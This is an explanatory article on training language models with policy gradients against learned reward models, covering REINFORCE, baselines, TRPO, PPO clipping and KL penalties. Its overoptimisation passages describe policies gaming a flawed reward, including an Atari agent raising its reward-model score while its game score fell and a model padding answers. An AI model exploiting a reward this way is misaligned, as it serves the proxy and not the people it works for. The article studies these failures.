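# Policy-gradient training of language models against learned reward models

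## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about its own output. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any response a single score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. RLHF usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

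The score only estimates what people would choose, and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model overrates. Much of the method described below is meant to use the score without optimizing it too far.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, shows how little human judgment this stage can involve. The developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but ignored its preference labels. Their model wrote the responses, an existing open reward model supplied every reward, and a penalty that grew with length discouraged padding.

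### The policy and the reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats until an end-of-text token comes up. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

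In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. It receives its reward once, after the last token. *Back to Basics* (2024) therefore treats the entire response as one action. The derivation below does the same, which shortens the mathematics.

The reward model r(x, y) usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

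P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people choose each one 50% of the time. A gap of one point predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of three points, 95%. To fit the model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the collected pairs. Zhao (2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the formula is used because it is tractable. Fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values also affect real labels.

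Only differences enter the formula, and this has a consequence that comes back several times. Add any constant c(x) to all the scores for one prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. Scores of 5 and 4 fit the comparison data exactly as well as scores of 105 and 104, so the data do not determine the zero point of the scale. Because the zero point can differ between prompts, a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show which response is better.

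### From a score to a gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. For a given prompt, training should raise the expected reward

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Differentiating gives

∇J(θ) = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

The reward stays outside the derivative because it does not depend on θ. (This holds for a frozen reward model. It becomes a delicate assumption once developers retrain the reward model on the policy's own output.)

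The sum has far too many terms to compute, and sampling cannot estimate it in this form, since the quantities ∇π(y | x) are not probabilities. The chain rule supplies the way out. Because ∇log π = ∇π / π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this gives

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

where E denotes the average over responses drawn from the policy. Now sampling works: draw some responses, multiply each one's log-probability gradient by its reward, and average. The logarithm also turns the product over tokens into a sum, so ∇log π(y | x) is just the sum of the gradients for the individual tokens. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this family of estimators under the name REINFORCE.

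The log-probability gradient points in the direction that makes the sampled response more probable, and the reward scales the step. The reward model's output enters the update only as a number, so training does not require differentiating through the reward model. This is convenient, but it also means that the update contains no information about why a response scored well.

### Baselines and advantages

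REINFORCE estimates are noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from the reward is the standard cure. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. Under that condition the term it adds to the gradient averages to zero:

E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step moves b outside the sum, which requires that b not depend on the response. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

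A small example shows the effect of subtracting a baseline. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, each one token long, with scores 5 and 4. The policy has one parameter θ, with π(A) = σ(θ), and currently gives A a probability of 0.8. The derivative of log π is then +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Each row below uses a different baseline, and a positive update raises the probability of A.

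| Baseline | Update if A comes up | Update if B comes up | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −3.20 | +0.16 | 1.68 |
| None, scores 105 and 104 | +21.00 | −83.20 | +0.16 | 41.68 |
| 4.8 (the expected reward) | +0.04 | +0.64 | +0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4.2 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 | 0 |

Without a baseline, every update reinforces whichever response was sampled, and only the average of many updates points in the correct direction. With the expected reward as baseline, sampling either response pushes the policy towards A, and the noise falls sevenfold. The second row shows the effect of the Bradley-Terry ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward changes no predicted preference, but it makes the estimator without a baseline almost useless. Because the data do not fix the reward's zero point, some form of centring is almost essential.

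Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, recall that the best baseline is a weighted average of rewards rather than the expected reward. Each reward is weighted by the squared norm of its response's log-probability gradient. In language models, that norm grows with response length, and length tends to correlate with reward, so they suspect that the plain mean may be far from optimal.

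Reward minus baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected. The exact definition gives each token an advantage of Q − V, where V is the expected final reward given the text before that token, and Q is the expected final reward once the token is added. Algorithms get the baseline in different ways. *Back to Basics* suggests a moving average of past rewards, InstructGPT (2022) used a trained value model, and DeepSeekMath (2024) compared each response with others to the same prompt.

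### Learning from an older policy's samples

The derivation assumed that the responses came from the policy being trained, which makes them on-policy data. After one gradient step the policy has changed, and the same responses are off-policy. Discarding them would be wasteful because generating text is slow, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Han and Hu point out a less obvious mismatch, which arises because large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to a token even when the parameters are identical.

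Importance weighting corrects for the difference. Call the copy of the policy that generated the batch the old policy, and define the probability ratio of a token as

ρ = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the old policy).

Multiplying each sample by its ratio turns an average over the old policy into an average over the current one. Suppose a few updates in the example have moved the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.9. The ratios are then 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for A and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for B. The reweighted average of the old samples' rewards is 0.8 × 1.125 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4.9, which equals the current policy's expected reward.

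The correction is right on average but can be far off in any one batch. For example, if a response has probability 1 in 1,000 under the old policy and 1 in 2 under the current one, about nine in ten batches of 100 samples will not contain it. When it does appear, it has a weight of 500 and dominates the batch.

Long responses make matters worse because the weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a weight of about 21,000. Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio alone, which stays near 1. Han and Hu explain that this ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the text leading up to it, which still comes from the old policy. The resulting gradient is that of a substitute objective, and improving the substitute reliably improves the real objective only when the two policies are close.

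Han and Hu show that truncating the ratios, or clipping them as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, can make the expected update depend on the arbitrary constant in the reward. The baseline proof relied on the weighted log-probability gradients averaging to zero, and with altered ratios they generally do not.

### Change per batch and total drift

If the policy moves beyond a certain distance on one batch, the samples in that batch stop being informative about it. The policies within that distance form the trust region around the old policy. This reason for limiting each update is purely statistical, so it would apply even with a perfect reward.

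Limiting total drift serves another purpose. Here developers keep a frozen earlier copy, the reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and measure how far the current policy has moved from it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ], averaged over responses drawn from π.

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows, in units called nats, as they separate. The move from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example comes to 0.037 nats. Training then maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence, and β sets the price of drift. Zhao derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

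π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 1, the probability of A would rise from 0.8 to 0.92 and stop there. Adding a constant to both scores again changes nothing, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this in general. The penalty discourages drift but doesn't prevent it. Because the weights grow exponentially with reward, if the reward model overrates a response by 5 points, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it 148 times the relative weight it should have.

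The literature uses these terms loosely (Zhao also calls the KL penalty a trust-region penalty), but Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, insists on distinguishing the two limits. The old policy is replaced with every new batch, so a limit measured from it restarts each time and doesn't bound the total change. Suppose every ratio were limited to at most 1.2 per batch. A one-token response that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could still pass one half after 35 batches without breaking the limit.

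*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) penalises the policy's distance from a running average of its own past parameters. Because this average follows the policy as it changes, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than where it ends up.

### How a learned reward misleads

A reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes training a new Atari-playing agent from scratch against a fully trained, frozen reward model. Over time, the score from the reward model rose while the actual game score plummeted. This divergence is an example of overoptimisation. Zhao gives a more mundane example from language models. If annotators favour detailed answers because the terse ones omit important qualifications, the reward model may pick up length as a sign of quality,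 and the policy then learns to pad its answers.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training may miss the best policy even with unlimited human comparisons of the starting policy's responses. They reason that, because no network reproduces human preferences exactly, the reward model that best fits human choices among those responses will generally differ from the one that best fits choices among a later policy's responses. They propose refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, with importance weights that favour pairs the current policy would be likely to produce. This improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. However, their error bound loosens in proportion to the largest weight, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy has moved furthest from the starting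 policy.

Overoptimisation is also hard to notice during training. The *Rufus-Air* developers tracked the reward on a separate set of prompts, but those scores also came from a reward model, so they could not expose flaws in the scoring itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that detection is difficult without fresh labels for the kinds of output the policy is exploring. The usual solution is to collect such labels and retrain.

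Retraining the reward model causes problems because it changes the policy's objective. People compare responses the policy produces, their comparisons train the reward model, and the reward model then shapes the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that errors can accumulate in this loop, and that they are hard to correct with feedback once the policy has stopped producing varied responses. *RRC* (2026) states that rewards that depend on the current policy break gradient ascent's assumption of a fixed objective and raise the variance of the gradient.

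Retraining the reward model can disturb the optimiser even when every predicted preference stays the same. For example, the old model might score A and B at 5 and 4, and the new one at 2 and 1. A baseline of 4.8 left over from the old scale still gives the right gradient on average, but the standard deviation of the gradient estimate jumps from 0.24 to 1.44 until the baseline adjusts to the new scale.

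Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared several retraining schedules on a language model with 9 billion parameters. Their offline version collected all comparisons from the starting policy and fitted the reward model once. The online version adjusted both networks after every batch of 64 prompts. Combined with a model of the reward's uncertainty, the online approach needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline version achieved with 200,000. (A larger reward model stood in for the human judges and drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the formula was true by construction, which it never quite is with people.)

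In the same experiments, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal worked better. The constant probably has an effect because this algorithm trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses. The baseline proof shows that a constant makes no difference on average for ordinary samples from the policy, but the constant doesn't cancel when samples are selected this way.

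## Robots and Atari games in 2017, with a reward that changed during training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using a reward model that changed throughout training. People gave feedback by watching pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picking the clip in which better things happened.

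A policy of this kind chooses a movement or a joystick press where a language model chooses a token. The reward model scores every moment of behaviour, not just the finished product, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares totals:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

Three processes run at the same time. The first runs the policy and updates it using the current reward model's scores. The second picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons received so far. No process waits for the others, so the reward can change between any two policy updates.

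The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward is the average of their outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the system draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and picks the ones on which the networks disagree most. This rule was crude, and on some tasks random pairs worked better. The fit also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a person prefers one option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward.

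Before using the rewards to train the policy, the system shifts them to a mean of zero and scales them to a fixed standard deviation. Retraining the reward model can shift the reward's zero point arbitrarily, which adds noise to the policy gradient. Centring the rewards removes both the shift and the noise it causes.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, though learning was less stable. Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons, generated from the true reward, did slightly better than those trained on the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

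Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human feedback beat one trained on the real score, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking other cars. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

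### The case for policy gradients

In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm could have optimised the learned reward. But Christiano and colleagues point out that this reward may be non-stationary, meaning that the same behaviour can earn different scores as training proceeds. They wanted methods that tolerate such changes, so they chose policy gradients. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari. A2C subtracts a value model's prediction as a baseline but, unlike TRPO, has no trust region.

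The main alternative was Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of each action and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning needs less new experience because it stores past experience in a large buffer and reuses it many times. But each experience is stored with the reward it received at the time. Suppose the old reward model scored A at 5 and B at 4, the new one scores A at 4 and B at 5, and 90% of the buffer dates from before the change. The average stored reward is then 4.9 for A and 4.1 for B, so the agent keeps preferring A. A policy-gradient method scores a fresh batch with the current reward model, so its updates can start favoring B immediately.

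The contrast is only approximate, because A2C, as used here, sums five steps of reward and uses the value model to estimate the rest. A value model trained on the old reward therefore biases the update until the model learns the new one.

Christiano and colleagues cite adversarial imitation learning as a precedent. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained policies to copy an expert without a given reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy is rewarded for actions that look like the expert's. Each iteration refits the discriminator and then takes one TRPO step, so the reward changes with each policy update. On the harder of nine control tasks, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

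So policy gradients can work with a reward that changes during training. These experiments didn't test whether they cope better than the alternatives, because the rival methods that learned a reward also took TRPO steps. Ho and Ermon chose TRPO to keep noise in the gradient from changing the policy too much, and did not mention the changing reward as a reason.

Later work handled the changing reward differently, by recomputing the rewards for stored experience. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a Q-learning agent learned from a buffer of a million past steps, and the system recomputed the rewards with the current reward model each time it sampled a batch. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel relabelled the entire buffer after every update to the reward model. Their agents outperformed earlier preference-based methods on walking and manipulation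 tasks, partly because of a preliminary phase of free exploration. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls relabelling integral to PEBBLE and describes three later algorithms built on that method.

Stale reward labels were a real problem for Q-learning, but relabelling deals with them without any policy gradient, which weakens the 2017 argument somewhat. The reasoning for keeping updates small comes from outside this argument, since A2C places no explicit limit on how far the policy moves.

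### Conservative policy iteration and TRPO

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, started from a weakness of greedy methods. A greedy method estimates the value of every action and switches to the best-looking one everywhere at once. If the estimates contain errors, the new policy can be much worse than the old one. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, only mixes in a little of the greedy policy:

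π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π_greedy

For a small enough α, this improves the policy whenever the greedy policy's actions have a positive advantage on average, even if some of them are bad. The guaranteed gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible loss grows roughly with α². The loss arises because the advantages are averaged over situations the old policy tends to reach, and a changed policy reaches different ones.

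The safe weight α on the greedy policy can be tiny. It depends on the discount rate γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and an average advantage of 0.1, their formula gives α = 0.00025, so the new policy would take its action from the greedy one about once in 4,000 actions.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies. They begin with an exact identity. Let J be the expected discounted reward, d(s) the discounted number of visits to state s (for a language model, a state would be the prompt and the text so far), and A_old(s, a) the advantage of action a under the old policy. Then

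J(new) = J(old) + Σ_s d_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

The awkward term is d_new, because nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it has run. TRPO replaces it with d_old, which the existing batch can estimate:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

This is the surrogate objective. Weighting each sampled action's advantage by its probability ratio gives an estimate of the inner sum. At the old policy, L and J have the same value and the same gradient, so a small enough step that improves one improves the other. Schulman and colleagues bound the error for larger steps:

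J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max_s D(π_old ‖ π_new), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here D is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative. If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is exactly J(old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must therefore have a higher true J as well. (*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates this bound for language models.)

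Taken literally, the bound allows hardly any movement. At γ = 0.995, the discount rate that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, C comes to 159,200 times ε. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises L subject to a fixed limit:

average over visited states of D(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ, with δ = 0.01 in the original experiments

The switch from the worst state to the average one was a practical shortcut. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later bounded, in terms of δ, how much worse a step inside this average trust region can make the policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that versions of conservative policy iteration that use approximate value functions still lack the original step-by-step guarantee.

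In practice the limit helped. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which uses almost the same search direction but a fixed step-size setting in place of a fixed KL limit. Even with the best setting they found, the natural gradient never got a simulated hopper or walker to move forward. TRPO managed both. (PPO, which OpenAI used on GPT-2 in 2019, replaces the constraint with clipping.)

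All of this evidence comes from tasks with a correct and unchanging reward. The guarantee applies to J, the expected reward under whatever reward function the developers supply. If a reward model has learned the wrong objective, the theorem guarantees steady improvement on that objective. Conservative updates can help with a flawed reward only if they leave the policy able to recover once the reward improves.

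### Recovering from a mistaken reward

On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes through the initial comparisons before the policy began to learn. This was meant to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. A policy with two possible actions is enough to show how a mistake could become hard to reverse.

Let p = σ(θ) be the probability of A, as in the earlier example with two responses. The gradient of the expected reward is then

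dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) [r(A) − r(B)]

Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores A above B, and training raises p. New comparisons then correct the reward model, so that it scores B one point above A. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. θ therefore starts to recover only slightly more slowly at 0.7 than at 0.5, but about 25 times more slowly at 0.99. A given change in θ also moves p less near the extremes, so p initially falls about 640 times more slowly from 0.99 than from 0.5.

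The table shows how many steps it takes to bring p back to 0.5, assuming exact gradients. The plain method uses a learning rate of 0.1, and the trust-region method takes the largest step allowed by a limit of 0.01 nats.

| Probability of A when the reward is corrected | Gradient, relative to p = 0.5 | Plain gradient steps back to 0.5 | Trust-region steps back to 0.5 | Random pairs that compare A with B |
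|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84% | about 36 | 3 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 36% | about 130 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4% | about 1,080 | 10 | 2% |

With plain gradients, the time to recover from an extreme starting point is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of the rarely chosen action. TRPO largely avoids this slowdown because it finds its direction by dividing the gradient by the curvature of the KL divergence. In this example the curvature is p(1 − p), which cancels the same factor in the gradient. Starting from 0.99, TRPO's first step roughly triples the probability of B.

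The same limit lets the policy go wrong just as fast. Under the mistaken reward, p rises from 0.5 to 0.70 after three trust-region steps and to 0.99 after ten. The damage therefore depends on how many updates the policy makes before the reward model is corrected. It is easy to undo if corrections arrive every three steps, but if they arrive every ten, a limit on each step offers little protection.

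Learning can be even slower with more than two actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that under a softmax policy each action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which reduces to the p(1 − p) rule when there are two actions. With three or more, the policy can get stuck on a mediocre action. Once the policy takes that action almost every time, occasional worse actions pull the average reward below the mediocre action's reward, so its advantage is positive and its probability rises further. In their example, the actions had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy started with 94% of its probability on the worst. It took more than 7,000 iterations to escape a suboptimal action. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy with another bad start stayed near a suboptimal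 action for about 8 million iterations.

These calculations assume that the gradient is known exactly, which makes every method look better than it would be in practice. If a policy picks A 99% of the time, 37% of batches of 100 will contain no example of B. Such a batch provides no direct evidence that B is better, and rescaling the gradient cannot supply any.

A policy that has become too sure of A slows its own recovery and also produces less of the data that would correct the reward model, since the comparisons come from the policy's own behaviour. Two randomly chosen samples include one A and one B with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the factor in the gradient. Out of 700 random pairs, about 294 would compare A with B at p = 0.7, but only about 14 at p = 0.99. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement helps, but it can only choose from what the policy produced. At p = 0.99, ten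 times as many candidate pairs would include about 140 that compare A with B.

### Too little exploration

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO, but they write that it relies on the trust region to ensure adequate exploration, and that exploration can therefore fall short when the reward changes. With a fixed reward, a policy can gradually lose its randomness without harm as it learns which actions work. If the reward changes late in training, the policy may have little randomness left, and the trust region's small steps then keep it narrow because they keep each new policy close to the previous one.

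Their remedy was an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that grows with the randomness of the policy. It was the only TRPO setting they adjusted. They set it to 0.01 on every robot task except the swimmer, where they used 0.001. *Exciting Action* (2024), a paper on humanoid walking, describes the bonus as the typical way to ensure enough exploration with TRPO, so it is not specific to changing rewards.

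The effect of such a bonus depends on the kind of action. In the two-action example, a bonus of 0.01 would hardly matter, because the best policy under a one-point gap would still choose the better action practically every time. The effect is larger for a robot's motor commands, which vary continuously. If a policy draws a command from a normal distribution, and reward falls off as half the squared distance from the best command, the same bonus keeps the standard deviation at 0.1 instead of letting it shrink to zero. The policy therefore keeps trying nearby commands, some of which may be better under the next reward model. Christiano and colleagues report no run without the adjustment, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

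An older example shows that small steps alone do not solve the problem. Kakade and Langford analysed a task with two states in which a policy initially spent 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learned to collect a modest reward in the first state, it visited the second less often, until the share fell as low as one in ten million. Learning practically stopped in the second state, where the policy needed to improve. They calculated this in the limit of an infinitely small learning rate, so smaller steps could not have prevented it. Their own algorithm combines conservative updates with restarts from a broad range of states, and the restarts ensure that it still samples the states the policy neglects.

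### Training without fresh comparisons

Christiano and colleagues also tested a variant in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and the policy then optimised a reward model that received no new data. They used synthetic comparisons, 700 for the robots and about 5,500 for Atari, and averaged the results over several runs.

The variant performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted only to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

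The full method kept the reward model up to date in several ways. On the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rest arrived at a rate that fell slowly during training. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that comparisons of new kinds of behaviour carried enough weight.

The Pong result is good evidence for collecting comparisons throughout training, but it provides almost no evidence for conservative updates, because the versions with and without fresh comparisons used the same optimiser. For Pong, that optimiser was A2C, which has no trust region. None of the six variants that Christiano and colleagues tried changed the size of the policy's updates or replaced policy gradients with Q-learning, so the experiments do not show whether smaller steps made the changing reward easier to follow.

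A trust region would probably not have kept the Pong policy out of its endless volley, because a policy that changes slowly can still end up there if the reward model isn't corrected along the way. A limit on total drift from the starting policy could have kept it close to the behaviour that the comparisons covered, but these policies started out untrained, so the limit would also have kept them playing at random. Such a limit is more useful for a pretrained language model, which already writes fluently before reinforcement learning begins.

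## GPT-2 in 2019, with clipped updates and a repeatedly retrained reward model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 using a reward model learned from human comparisons. Clipping discouraged large policy changes on any one batch, and a KL penalty discouraged cumulative drift from the model used at the start of reinforcement learning. In some experiments, they also retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training.

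The GPT-2 model had 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, it continued a passage from a book for 24 tokens, and people picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation, depending on the task. In two summarisation tasks, it summarised news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in up to 75 tokens.

People chose the best of four responses, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a score. It learned to predict people's choices with the formula

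P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and adding a constant to all four scores still changes nothing.

### How clipping works

TRPO solves a constrained problem at every update, which is complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient ascent, with several gradient steps on each batch. Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), builds the limit into the objective. For a token with probability ratio ρ and advantage A, PPO maximises

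L = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function returns ρ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearest endpoint. The table uses ε = 0.2, which worked best in the original experiments, and a token whose probability under the old policy was 0.10.

| Advantage | New probability | ρ | ρA | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
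| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

The gradient is zero once a token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. A good token at 0.13 and a bad token at 0.07 have both passed that limit, so moving them further doesn't increase the objective.

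The bad token at 0.13 has become 30% more probable although it did worse than expected. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that favours one token can also raise the probability of another. The clipped term alone would stay at −1.2 and provide no gradient to correct the increase. The objective therefore takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, here −1.3, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

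Schulman and colleagues describe the minimum as a pessimistic bound. It never exceeds the unclipped objective, because it limits the gain from an improvement but includes any deterioration in full.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. The last average is negative because the unrestricted policy ended up far worse than random on one task. The experiment supports clipping as a way to reuse samples safely, but it did not test flawed rewards, since the rewards in these tasks were correct and fixed.

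### Why clipping is not a hard limit

The gradient for a token vanishes only after its ratio has left the interval. As Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, this does not limit the size of a single step, so one large step can go far outside the interval. On the first gradient step of each batch, the current policy still equals the old one, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps per batch, so clipping could influence only the last three.

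A ratio that has left the interval can also keep moving. The token's own gradient is zero, but gradients from other tokens still change the shared parameters, and many optimisers carry momentum from earlier steps. On standard control tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the overall gradient pushed clipped samples further out in 25% to 45% of cases. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the nominal ceiling was 1.2. They proposed reversing the slope of the objective outside the interval, so that the gradient pulls the ratio back.

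The policy could change a great deal even if every ratio in the batch stayed inside the interval, because the batch contains only the tokens that the old policy sampled. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave that token at 0.10 while moving the others to 0.001 and 0.899. The measured ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy would be 2.8 nats, about 280 times the limit that TRPO used. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions the divergence can be infinite. For this reason, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO's test as a noisy, single-sample estimate of how much the policy has changed.

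The optimiser's settings can matter as much as the clip width. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the GPT-2 style experiments and recorded the ratios early in training. With the original software, they ranged from 0.74 to 1.23 and clipping affected fewer than 0.5% of tokens, so the small learning rate, rather than clipping, probably kept the steps small. With the same clip width but another software library's version of the same optimiser, Adam, the ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.81. That version handles a small stabilising constant differently and takes larger steps at the start.

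Clipping can also make a policy settle too early on mediocre actions. Hsu and colleagues built a task with 100 actions, of which half earned nothing, 49 or so earned about 0.5 and one earned 1. PPO with clipping got stuck on mediocre actions in about half of the runs. When a batch didn't include the best action, the update raised the probabilities of the mediocre ones by up to about 20%, which made the best action rarer in the next batch. With a learning rate 100 times lower, clipping still failed in 15% of runs, while a KL penalty measured from the old policy succeeded in all 20 runs. These failures occurred even though the reward was correct. A policy that had narrowed in this way under a flawed reward would have trouble improving after the reward was corrected.

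### The penalised reward

To limit total drift, Ziegler and colleagues changed the reward itself. PPO maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, and the reference policy π_ref is GPT-2 before reinforcement learning. For the style tasks, π_ref had also received some extra training on books. The deduction, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

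The logarithm splits the penalty into one term per token. If a token has a probability of 0.10 under the reference policy and 0.13 under the current one, its term subtracts β log 1.3, or 0.26β, from the reward. If the current probability is 0.07, the term adds 0.36β. The total penalty for a single response can therefore be negative, although the average penalty can never be. The reward model's score is added only at the last token.

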